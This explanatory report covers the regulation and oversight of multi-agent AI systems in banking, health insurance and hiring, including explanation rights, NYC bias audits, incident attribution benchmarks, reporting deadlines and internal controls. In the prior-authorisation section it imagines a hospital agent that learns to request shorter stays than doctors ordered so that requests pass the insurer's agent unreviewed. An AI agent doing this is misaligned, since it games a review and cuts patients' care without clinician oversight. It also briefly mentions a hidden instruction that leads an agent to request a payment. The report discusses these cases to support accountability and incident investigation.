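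The same gap exists in the loan example. The bank draws as strongly as possible on the supplier's figure, because it refuses anyone with an income under 35,000. But SCHUFA had predicted how likely the woman was to repay, while the supplier's agent only reported what somebody earns. A court might decide that reading a payslip is too different from judging a person to fall under the same rules. The applicant would have to win that argument to demand an explanation from the supplier under those rules, but not to demand one from the bank, whose credit agent refused the loan with no human involved.

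In February 2025 the court clarified what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to learn, in terms she could understand, which of her data the company behind the check had used and how. A copy of the formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. The refused borrower could similarly be told, "with an income of 35,000 we would have approved the loan". A borrower who earned 52,000 would then know that something was wrong.

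Britain relaxed its version of Article 22 with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows fully automated decisions in more cases but keeps the rights to be told about them, to challenge them and to have a person intervene.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list, if they consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a human, such as a loan officer, made the final decision. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and its practical value depends on the high-risk rules, most of which start in December 2027. The duty falls only on the deployer, so a bank that doesn't know how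 its supplier reads payslips can explain only that a supplier provided the figure.

### California and Colorado from January 2027

Two American states start enforcing broader rules on 1 January 2027. California's are regulations under its consumer privacy act. Colorado's are in a law that legislators have already rewritten once. Its first AI Act, passed in 2024, never took effect, and LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) dates its repeal and replacement to 14 May 2026. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares the two sets of rules, and 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, adds Colorado's deadlines:

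| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Makes a significant decision without human involvement | Materially influences a consequential decision |
| Firms covered | Those above a threshold, such as about $28 million in yearly revenue | Any size, including non-profits |
| Before the decision | A notice explaining how the system works and how to opt out | A short notice, which can be a prominent public one |
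| After a bad outcome | Access to the output and how the firm used it, and an appeal to a person if the firm offers no opt-out | A plain explanation within 30 days, correction of wrong data, and human review |

California sets a demanding test for human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who sees only the figure 24,000 and the label "verified" would arguably fail the second requirement, because the payslip is also relevant. But the state's privacy act exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, so these rules probably don't apply to many of a bank's loan files, even though they list lending as a significant decision.

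Colorado's law is better for the refused borrower. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to show customers all the data AI used to deny them a loan, which should include the 24,000 figure. Customers will have a right to correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Annual pay seems to be a fact, but a supplier whose agent returns an "estimated income" might call it a prediction. A bank could avoid that dispute by treating anything copied or calculated from a document as correctable.

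Enforcement will be lenient at first. Individuals can't sue under the new law, 葉 notes, and until 2030 firms get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was knowing or repeated. The attorney general published draft rules in August, revised them on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" isn't binding. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that banks and technology companies also fear conflicts with existing law, while the privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations asked for stronger rules. The Chamber's concern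 about timing is reasonable, since a bank can't easily renegotiate its suppliers' contracts in a few weeks.

### A hospital's agent asks an insurer's agent

US health insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient receives it. Under California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. If an insurer uses AI, the AI's output must be based on the patient's own history and circumstances, not only on group data.

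Suppose a hospital's discharge agent requests 14 days in a rehabilitation clinic for a 58-year-old patient who has had a hip operation. The insurer's agent compares the patient with similar patients and predicts that nine days will be enough.

| Reply from the insurer's agent | May it send this without a clinician? |
|---|---|
| Approves 14 days | Yes |
| Approves nine days | No, because it modifies the care |
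| Refuses | No |
| Asks for a missing surgical report | Probably |
| Keeps asking for documents it doesn't need | No, if this delays care over medical necessity, but that is hard to prove |

The rule makes approving a request easier than refusing it, which is sensible because a wrong refusal can harm the patient. But it assumes that the hospital's agent requests the care the doctor ordered. Suppose that agent has learned from earlier cases that the insurer's agent approves nine days immediately but sends longer requests to a physician, who takes three days to answer. If the hospital rewards its agent for quick discharges, the agent may start asking for nine days even when the doctor ordered more. The stay would then be shortened without any clinician deciding to do so, and because the insurer approves every request in full, neither firm's log would show a refusal and the patient would have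 nothing to appeal. The hospital should record what the treating doctor ordered and alert that doctor whenever its agent asks for less.

California's act doesn't cover employers that pay their staff's medical claims themselves, or Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over the government's own insurance. But federal rules for Medicare Advantage also require a suitably qualified health professional to review refusals based on medical necessity. In 2024 the federal Medicare agency said that an algorithm may assist but that the insurer must look at the individual patient. Since January 2026, these plans have had to answer requests within seven days, or 72 hours if urgent, and give a specific reason for each refusal. In January 2027 they are due to start accepting requests through a standard software interface, which will make it much easier for one agent to send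 a request to another.

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth shows how hard it is to tell whether a clinician really made a decision. In 2023, families sued the company over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that staff followed the tool over doctors' advice and that its error rate was 90%. That figure is the share of appealed coverage refusals that were reversed. The families also said that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and people with strong cases are more likely to do so, so the figure can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims, largely because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims proceed. UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that clinical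 staff and physicians would decide, so the court could consider whether the company had kept that promise.

The other case followed a 2023 report by the news organisation ProPublica that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that its software was a simple sorting tool for cheap, routine tests that patients had already had. Even so, at that speed a physician's name on a refusal is very weak evidence that the physician made the decision. An insurer that wants to show that its clinicians decide should log which documents each one opened and for how long.

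### What New York's audit law requires

Explaining a decision to one applicant won't reveal that software rejects women more often than men, because that pattern is only visible across many applicants. New York City tried to address this by requiring employers to test their hiring software and publish the results. The law covers hiring and promotion, not loans or medical care, but banks and hospitals are large employers, and no other compulsory audit of this kind has been studied as much.

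Under New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, an employer may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of violation counts separately. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

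The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US agencies treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, though this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. The New York law sets no minimum, so it doesn't prevent an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.3 and continuing to use the tool.

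### What researchers and state auditors found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers asked 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers and look for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the research team found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

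Those numbers don't give the share of employers that broke the law, because an employer without an audit might use no such software or might believe the law doesn't cover what it uses. The researchers call this "null compliance", since an outsider can't tell whether an employer's silence is lawful. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The students also couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, and the sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell graduates. Still, ordinary applicants are unlikely to do better than trained searchers, who needed half an hour and usually failed.

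The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, and published the review in December 2025. It covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

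The department had picked those 32 companies from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had published audits. So neither the department nor the state's auditors tested the larger group that had published none.

In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the department's commissioner, told the city council that the department had received few complaints, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, and had received no new money for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). One would expect few complaints if most calls are misdirected and most applicants don't know that software rejected them. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power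 to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and seldom did.

That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money, a new research and analytics division, and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now.

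### How employers could put themselves outside the law

The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rule, software does this when an employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that result more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person.

Whether an employer needs an audit depends on how it describes its own hiring process. Two banks could rent the same screening tool, and only the one that says the tool's score counts most would need an audit. The law has no procedure for challenging the other bank's description, and nobody outside the bank can check it.

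Agents probably make it easier for employers to avoid the rule. Suppose a hospital uses four agents to score nursing applicants on qualifications, experience, a written answer and availability, and a fifth to add up the scores. Each score counts for 25%, so none outweighs another. The hospital could say that it uses four minor tools, none of them covered by the rule, although software alone picks the candidates. The city should reply that the total is also a score and that the hospital relies on nothing else. That is the better reading of the rule, but someone has to look at the whole network to apply it. An agent that writes a paragraph about each candidate without giving a score is an even harder case, because the rule covers predictions and classifications, and a recruiter may simply follow the tone of the text. No study has shown that employers split tools up to avoid the rule.

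Colorado's wording is harder to avoid because it covers software that guides or assists a decision, as long as its influence is more than trivial. California's test has a weakness similar to New York's, since a firm can leave its scope by adding a human reviewer, but California does specify what the reviewer must do.

### Do compulsory audits work?

The published audits are few but revealing, and without the law the public would probably have seen none of them. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. *Null Compliance* had found only nine such ratios among 386. The results are closer than they look because the 53% refers to whole audits, each of which can contain dozens of ratios.

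Even without enforcement, the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether this helped applicants is unknown, since nobody has to publish impact ratios for human recruiters.

Supporters can also argue that people rarely win disputes about software they can't examine. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) groups employment disputes by how much access the challengers had to evidence. Challengers had full access in a case against the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which ended in a $365,000 payment. Uber and Lyft drivers had no access and lost, but they lost because of clauses that sent their disputes to private arbitration, so the comparison doesn't prove that evidence made the difference.

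Against this, many of the audits measured very little. Gerchick and colleagues found one that used randomly generated scores in place of real applicants. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave such people out of the calculation. Take the 100 women above, 40 of whom advanced, and add 50 applicants whose sex nobody recorded. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women lies between these limits:

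```
lowest:   40 / (100 + 50)        = 0.27   impact ratio 0.53
highest:  (40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.60   impact ratio 1.20
```

Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios the researchers could test might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%.

Auditors may also pool data from several employers. Suppose one employer advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, and another advances 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. Each has an impact ratio of 0.6, but the pooled ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's own worked example pools data this way.

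Publishing a bad result is also risky, because it gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination claim. Such a claim could cost far more than the fine for not publishing, which *Null Compliance* puts at no more than $547,500 a year. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. As long as withholding a bad result can cost less than publishing it, most published audits will be favourable.

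An impact ratio would also have missed the misread payslip, unless people paid every two weeks belonged mainly to one group. Firms would have to test their agents for accuracy separately. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that agents keep evidence for every claim they make about a candidate. An auditor could use that evidence to compare groups and to check single cases against their sources.

New York's experience is a poor argument against compulsory audits in general, because employers decided whether they were covered, the law itself attached no consequences to the results, and hardly anyone checked compliance. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send every audit to the enforcing agency for a public register, keep old audits online and state which version of the tool they tested. To address null compliance, the city could also require every employer above a certain size to file a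 short annual declaration listing the software and agents it uses in hiring and its reasons for treating any of them as exempt. An employer with nothing to audit could complete the declaration in a few minutes, and the city would know which employers to question.

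## Investigating and reporting incidents

Firms use annual audits to look for patterns across many decisions, but they also have to deal with individual failures, which they usually find out about through a complaint or an alert. They must find the step that went wrong, correct it and decide whether to tell a regulator, sometimes within hours.

### Why the last agent is often not at fault

In the loan example, the credit agent refused the application and the letter agent explained the refusal, so an investigator would naturally suspect those two first. But both did what the bank had asked with the information they had. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, offer a test that leads past them. A mistake is a "decisive error" if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow from the correction, would turn the failure into a success. If several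 mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Let Z be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for a run that succeeds:

```
decisive step = the earliest step t for which
                Z(original run) = 1  and  Z(run with step t corrected) = 0
```

For the refused loan, this is the step where the supplier's agent misread the two-weekly payslip. With that step corrected, the credit agent approves the loan.

In longer tasks, the decisive error can occur many steps before the end. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,140 failed runs and found a median of 48 recorded steps after the decisive error. In 28% of the runs, more than 100 steps followed it. In one run, an agent planning a trip treated the nightly price of a room as the price for two nights. Later agents checked the plan and corrected a different mistake in the budget, but kept the wrong room price.

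An error can also start with a later agent. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a task that involved counting the films that appear in two rankings. One agent retrieved the right table, but another overlooked a film in it, so the final answer was five instead of six. The investigator therefore has to check what each agent received as well as what it produced.

Researchers also disagree about which agent to blame when a check fails. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for the point at which failure became inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent, whose job is to catch such errors, misses it, they blame the second. If the bank had told its credit agent to compare the income figure with the application form, this rule would shift the blame from the supplier's agent to the bank's. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*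 (2026), experts record more than one answer where several are defensible. A bank should also record more than one, because it needs to correct both the misreading and the missing check. None of these definitions determines legal liability.

### How well software finds the cause

Finding the decisive error by hand is slow. For their 2025 benchmark, Who&When, Zhang, Yin and colleagues had three experts label 184 failures from 127 agent systems. The work took 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then had language models look for the error by reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half that contained the error. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%.

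Results have improved a lot since then, though they depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best result in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, DeFA in 2026 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, DeFA on 300 text cases | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| TraceElephant, from full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| LongRCA Bench, best method in the original study | 51.1% | 24.1% |

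DeFA first identifies which earlier steps each step took information from, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. A log that recorded the source of every result would already contain many of these links, which should make this kind of analysis easier.

Some of the progress comes from better models. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reran older methods on current models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found the right step in 28% of Who&When cases when given the whole log in one prompt, and CoLFA's own method found it in 46%. But these tests also gave the model the correct answer to each task, while the 2025 figures average runs with and without it. A bank investigating a refusal may not know the correct answer until somebody checks the payslip.

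The 80% figure for Who&When Pro overstates how well methods would perform on real incidents. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's creators made successful runs fail by inserting one error into each. Real incidents can involve several mistakes, and the benchmark's runs average only 7.5 steps. LongRCA Bench uses natural failures that average 156 steps, and even the best methods miss the exact step about three times out of four. Their 51% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault is only 11 percentage points higher than the 40% achieved by always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task.

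People also find these cases hard. When two annotators independently labelled the same LongRCA failure, they chose the same agent 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. Some of the software's apparent errors may therefore be reasonable answers that differ from the official one.

Missing information makes the task much harder. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the descriptions of the system, the share of correct steps fell from 30% to 17%. The bank in the loan example has a similar problem because it sees the supplier's answer but not what the supplier's agent read. Letting the investigating software rerun the system from a suspected step raised the share to 33%.

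None of these tests uses a bank's or hospital's own logs, and most of their tasks involve searching the web, writing code or planning trips. The software is useful for choosing which steps to examine first, and it can save computation. Luo and colleagues' method used about 22,000 tokens (pieces of words) per LongRCA failure, while checking every step separately used up to 950,000. A person should still confirm the cause before the bank reports it to a supervisor, preferably by correcting the suspected step and running the case again.

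### When the logs are missing

Sometimes an investigator has only the final text, for example because somebody pasted an agent's report into an email. *Auditable Agents* (Nian and colleagues) describes a way to recover part of the history using a hidden signal in the text. The method comes from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes how likely it is to choose particular tokens. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the text and calculates how well the tokens in the window match each agent's key on average. The auditor marks a handover where the best-matching key changes.

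The researchers tested this with four to six agents that worked in a chain, around a central agent or in a tree. The method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. In a second experiment, they removed the agents' names from Who&When logs and asked a model which agent had caused the failure:

| Log given to the model | Right agent, across three search methods |
|---|---|
| Names intact, no hidden signal | 35% to 54% |
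| Names removed, no hidden signal | 0% to 4% |
| Names removed, then recovered from the signal | 22% to 24% |

Recovering the names is clearly better than having none, but the model still identified the wrong agent as being at fault in more than three-quarters of cases. The method also recovers only the order in which agents contributed to the text, so it can't show which messages they exchanged, whether they followed the rules or whether anyone altered a log.

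The method also requires every supplier to add the signal before anything goes wrong and to give its key to a trusted auditor. The researchers assume that the agents are honest. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal. The method would probably not help with the misread payslip, because a figure such as 24,000 contains too few tokens to carry a reliable signal. It would suit a long credit report or a patient summary better.

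### Who must report, and by when

A firm often has to report before it knows the cause. These are the main duties in force or on the way:

| Rule | Trigger | Who tells whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | A major incident involving a financial firm's computer systems | The firm tells its financial supervisor | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, an update within 72 hours of the first notice, a final report within a month of the update |
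| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | The provider tells the market surveillance authority where it happened | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| US banks' 36-hour rule | An incident that materially disrupts a bank, or probably will | The bank tells its main federal regulator | 36 hours after deciding that such an incident has occurred |
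| HIPAA | Someone obtains, uses or discloses unsecured patient data without permission, unless the risk is low | The hospital tells patients and the health department, plus local media if over 500 residents of a state are affected | 60 days after discovery, but for under 500 patients the department can wait until 60 days after the year ends |
| FDA device reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | The hospital tells the manufacturer, and also the FDA about a death. The manufacturer tells the FDA | 10 working days for hospitals, usually 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed |
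| GDPR | A breach of security that exposes, alters or destroys personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The firm responsible for the data tells the data protection authority | 72 hours after becoming aware, if feasible |

DORA also requires a bank to tell customers promptly if a major incident affects their financial interests. Under the GDPR, a firm must tell people without undue delay about a breach of their personal data if the risk to them is high.

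Under DORA, an incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or crosses at least two thresholds. These thresholds include costs above €100,000, more than 10% of the service's customers affected, and harm to data that prevents the firm from meeting its legal duties. An agent's mistake involves no intruder, so the bank has to check it against the thresholds.

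The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that finds one must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. In September 2025 the European Commission published draft guidelines with a reporting form. Under the draft, a wrong AI analysis that leads a doctor to harm a patient can count as an indirect cause. A breach of fundamental rights counts as a serious incident only if it is significant and large in scale. The reporting duty in Article 73 will have little practical effect until most of the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

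FDA reporting requirements apply only if the software is a medical device. A dosing agent may well be one, but an agent that books appointments is not.

### One leak, several clocks

Suppose the supplier from the loan example updates its agent on a Monday. The new version attaches other applicants' payslips to its answers, and the bank's letter agent emails the payslips to the wrong people. The leak affects 3,000 customers in the EU, and the bank expects it to cost more than €100,000.

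| Time | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | The first payslips go out | No deadline starts, because nobody knows |
| Monday 14:00 | The supplier notices | It must tell the bank without undue delay |
| Tuesday 10:00 | The supplier tells the bank | The 24-hour DORA limit and the 72-hour GDPR limit start |
| Tuesday 15:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major | The first DORA notice is due by 19:00 |
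| Tuesday 18:00 | The bank sends the first DORA notice | An update is due by Friday 18:00 |
| Friday 10:00 | The bank notifies the data protection authority | This is the last moment under the GDPR |
| Friday 18:00 | The bank sends the DORA update | The final report is due in a month |

The bank makes both sets of reports. It can pay the supplier to submit the DORA notices, but remains responsible for them. If it still lacks some facts on Friday morning, it can send the data protection authority what it knows and add the rest later. It should also warn the 3,000 customers without waiting for the final report, since identity thieves can use payslips.

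In this case, the supplier knew for 20 hours before the bank did. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, the bank counts as aware once the supplier informs it, so the supplier's delay doesn't use up the bank's 72 hours. But the delay leaves the bank's customers unprotected, and the supplier's duty to notify the bank "without undue delay" is open to interpretation. A bank could require notice by contract within a fixed time, such as four hours. If the supplier's other customers are affected, each of them needs a notice too.

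If the bank notices first, its deadlines start before it can get answers from the supplier. The start is less clear if a monitoring agent raises an alert on Monday morning and no employee reads it until Tuesday. The GDPR allows a short investigation to establish whether a breach has happened, but a supervisor is unlikely to accept an unread alert as an excuse, so a cautious bank would count from the alert.

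HIPAA is clearer on this. A hospital's 60-day deadline starts when it knows of a breach or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the supplier is legally the hospital's agent, the supplier's knowledge counts as the hospital's, so the hospital can lose part of its 60 days before it hears of the breach. A supplier that isn't a legal agent has its own 60 days to tell the hospital, and the hospital's deadline normally starts when the supplier tells it.

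The same leak at a US bank might not trigger the 36-hour rule, because the bank can still serve its customers and the rule exists to warn regulators about banks that may stop working. Under that rule, the supplier must warn banks only if its service is, or probably will be, materially affected for at least four hours. Firms therefore shouldn't treat it as a general rule for data leaks. Under separate federal guidance, banks should notify their regulator as soon as possible when someone gains unauthorised access to sensitive customer information, and state laws usually require notices to customers.

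### Harms that nobody has to report

Suppose instead that the supplier's agent misreads the payslips of 400 applicants over six months but leaks nothing. The bank refuses loans it should have approved, and perhaps none of the rules in the table requires a report.

Under the GDPR, the bank has broken its duty to keep accurate data, but it doesn't have to notify the authority because there was no security breach. The US 36-hour rule doesn't apply because the bank never stopped working. Article 73 might eventually apply if the mistakes amounted to large-scale discrimination, but people paid every two weeks are not a protected group.

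DORA comes closest. It requires firms to combine incidents that happen at least twice in six months with the same apparent cause, and to report them if together they count as major. But an incident must first compromise the security of the firm's systems. A bank could argue that its systems were secure and the agent made a mistake, and a supervisor could reply that wrong income figures damage the integrity of the bank's data. Britain has a broader rule, which requires firms to tell the FCA anything the regulator would reasonably expect to know, and that should include 400 wrongly refused loans.

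Regulators also don't see most near misses. If a hidden instruction makes an agent request a payment and the payment system blocks it, there is usually nothing to report, even though the same instruction may work at another bank. Under DORA, firms may report significant cyber threats but don't have to. If a nurse catches a doubled dose before giving it to a child, the hospital doesn't have to tell the FDA. But if the dosing software is a medical device, a manufacturer that learns of the malfunction must report it when a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This is a good model for agents because it bases the duty to report on the harm a repeat could cause, even if nobody was hurt the first time.

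### The plan for a single EU reporting point

The leak required two sets of reports about the same event, with different authorities and deadlines. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would let firms send reports through one website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the principle as "report once, share many".

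The proposal would also reduce the number of data breach reports. According to Conventus Law, firms would notify the data protection authority only of breaches that pose a high risk, and would have 96 hours instead of 72. In the timeline, the bank's deadline would move from Friday to Saturday morning. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that firms covered by NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, would report through the website, but the triggers and deadlines for their reports would stay the same.

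This is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks with the Parliament come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Firms must follow the current deadlines until a new law takes effect.

The Commission's proposal also leaves out AI incidents, as Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out. A firm that reports a leak through the new website could therefore still have to report it separately under the AI Act. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks legislators to include AI Act reports and use one template. That seems sensible, especially since legislators could add AI incidents before most of the duties to report them begin.

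### Reports designed for agents

A form designed for a computer failure has fields for when the system went down and how many customers it affected, but may have none for which agent delegated the task or which model it was using. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that investigators get the agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools. Investigators would look for causes in how developers built the system, the circumstances in which it worked, and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding an instruction.

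Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card", which a firm would complete before anything goes wrong. One question on the card is what happens when logs are missing, redacted or separated from the agent's output. A bank could ask its supplier to answer this before signing a contract, while the bank still has bargaining power.

A useful report on the 400 refused loans would record the supplier's agent and its version, the delegation from the bank, the misread field, the first and last affected applications, and how the bank found the error. It would also record whether the supplier has other customers, which is probably the most valuable detail to a supervisor, who could warn other banks before their applicants complain. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, but it does not apply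 to banks that use those models.

Companies object that more forms would take staff away from fixing the problem. DIGITALEUROPE also complains about inconsistent deadlines and about having to send updates before firms have anything new to report. These are fair points, particularly in the first hours of an incident. The AI Act already reduces some duplication. If the provider of a system on the high-risk list has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights duties.

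The average cost of reporting incidents appears modest. According to slides published by the Council of the EU, a single reporting point would halve reporting costs and save an estimated €41.5 million a year across 160,000 organisations covered by NIS2. That is about €260 each, which implies they now spend roughly €520 a year on average. The estimate leaves out firms that report only under other laws, and a bank with a major incident will spend far more than the average. Even so, cost alone is a weak reason to reject adding a few fields about agents to incident reports.

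A better objection is that firms may hide near misses if a report could be used against them in court. US aviation has addressed this since 1976 by letting pilots report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which doesn't enforce aviation rules. Banks and hospitals could send a quarterly summary of near misses to a body that can't fine them. They should report faults sooner if the agent is one that several firms rent.

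## Controls a firm places on its agents

In the example of the 400 misread payslips, the bank wrongly refused loans for six months before it noticed. Firms use internal controls to find such mistakes sooner and limit the damage. For AI agents, these controls usually start with a list of the agents and end with a way to switch them off. Each control can fail, and supervisors differ on how much to prescribe.

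### An inventory of agents

An inventory lists every agent a firm runs or rents, along with its purpose and the person responsible for it. On 4 November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, gave its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. As a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explains, a bank may document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, who may start it, what it can access, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank's entry for the supplier's payslip reader could look like this:

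| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of lending operations |
| Purpose | Read payslips and return annual income |
| Not for | Judging whether an applicant can afford a loan |
| Can access | Payslips for open applications |
| Who uses the output | The credit agent, which refuses anyone under 35,000 |
| Approved version | 3.8.1 |
| Suspend if | Checks find the same type of error twice |
| Fallback | Loan officers read the payslips |

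The firm can compile these entries from supplier contracts, login records and conversations with staff. It can then use them to look up whom to call when an agent goes wrong and to find every process that relies on a faulty version.

A firm's inventory of its AI agents tends to be incomplete or out of date. An employee may connect an agent to a work account without telling anyone, or a supplier may update one without notice. The firm can find some of these gaps by regularly comparing the inventory with its gateway's logs. An agent that appears only in the logs is unregistered, and one that appears only in the inventory may no longer be needed.

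### Limits on what an agent may do alone

The next control sets how much freedom an agent has. It works best when the firm grades each type of action, because the same agent may do both harmless and risky things:

| Level | What the agent may do | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest | Draft a reply to a complaint |
| 2 | Act once a person approves | Refuse a loan |
| 3 | Act alone within fixed limits | Approve a loan under 5,000 |
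| 4 | Act alone while people monitor it | Ask an applicant for a missing payslip |

The firm chooses a level based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the action is reversible. The OCC advises examiners that a bank may classify risk by the potential consequences, the amount of agency it hands over and the degree of human oversight, not by how sophisticated the technology is. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps with internal drafts.

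The bank might put the supplier's agent in the lowest risk group because it only reads documents, even though loan approval depends on the figure it produces. The bank should grade an agent by the most serious decision that relies on its output. Managers may also raise an agent's limit because nothing has gone wrong for months, though a good record on loans of 3,000 is weak evidence about loans of 50,000.

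### The policy enforcement point

A written limit doesn't stop an agent from exceeding it. A policy enforcement point is a component that every action must pass through and that can allow, block or escalate it. It receives the requested action, the agent's identity and authority, and any facts the rules need. It returns a decision and writes a log entry. The bank could give it this rule:

```
if   action = "record refusal"
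and  verified income differs from stated income by more than 10%
then escalate to a loan officer
```

This rule would have stopped the refusal if the applicant had stated an income of 52,000. A check on permissions alone would have allowed the refusal, because the credit agent had permission to refuse loans. *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026), a paper from Dubai's financial regulator, the DFSA, similarly distinguishes between controlling the actions an agent may take and controlling the outcomes a firm intends.

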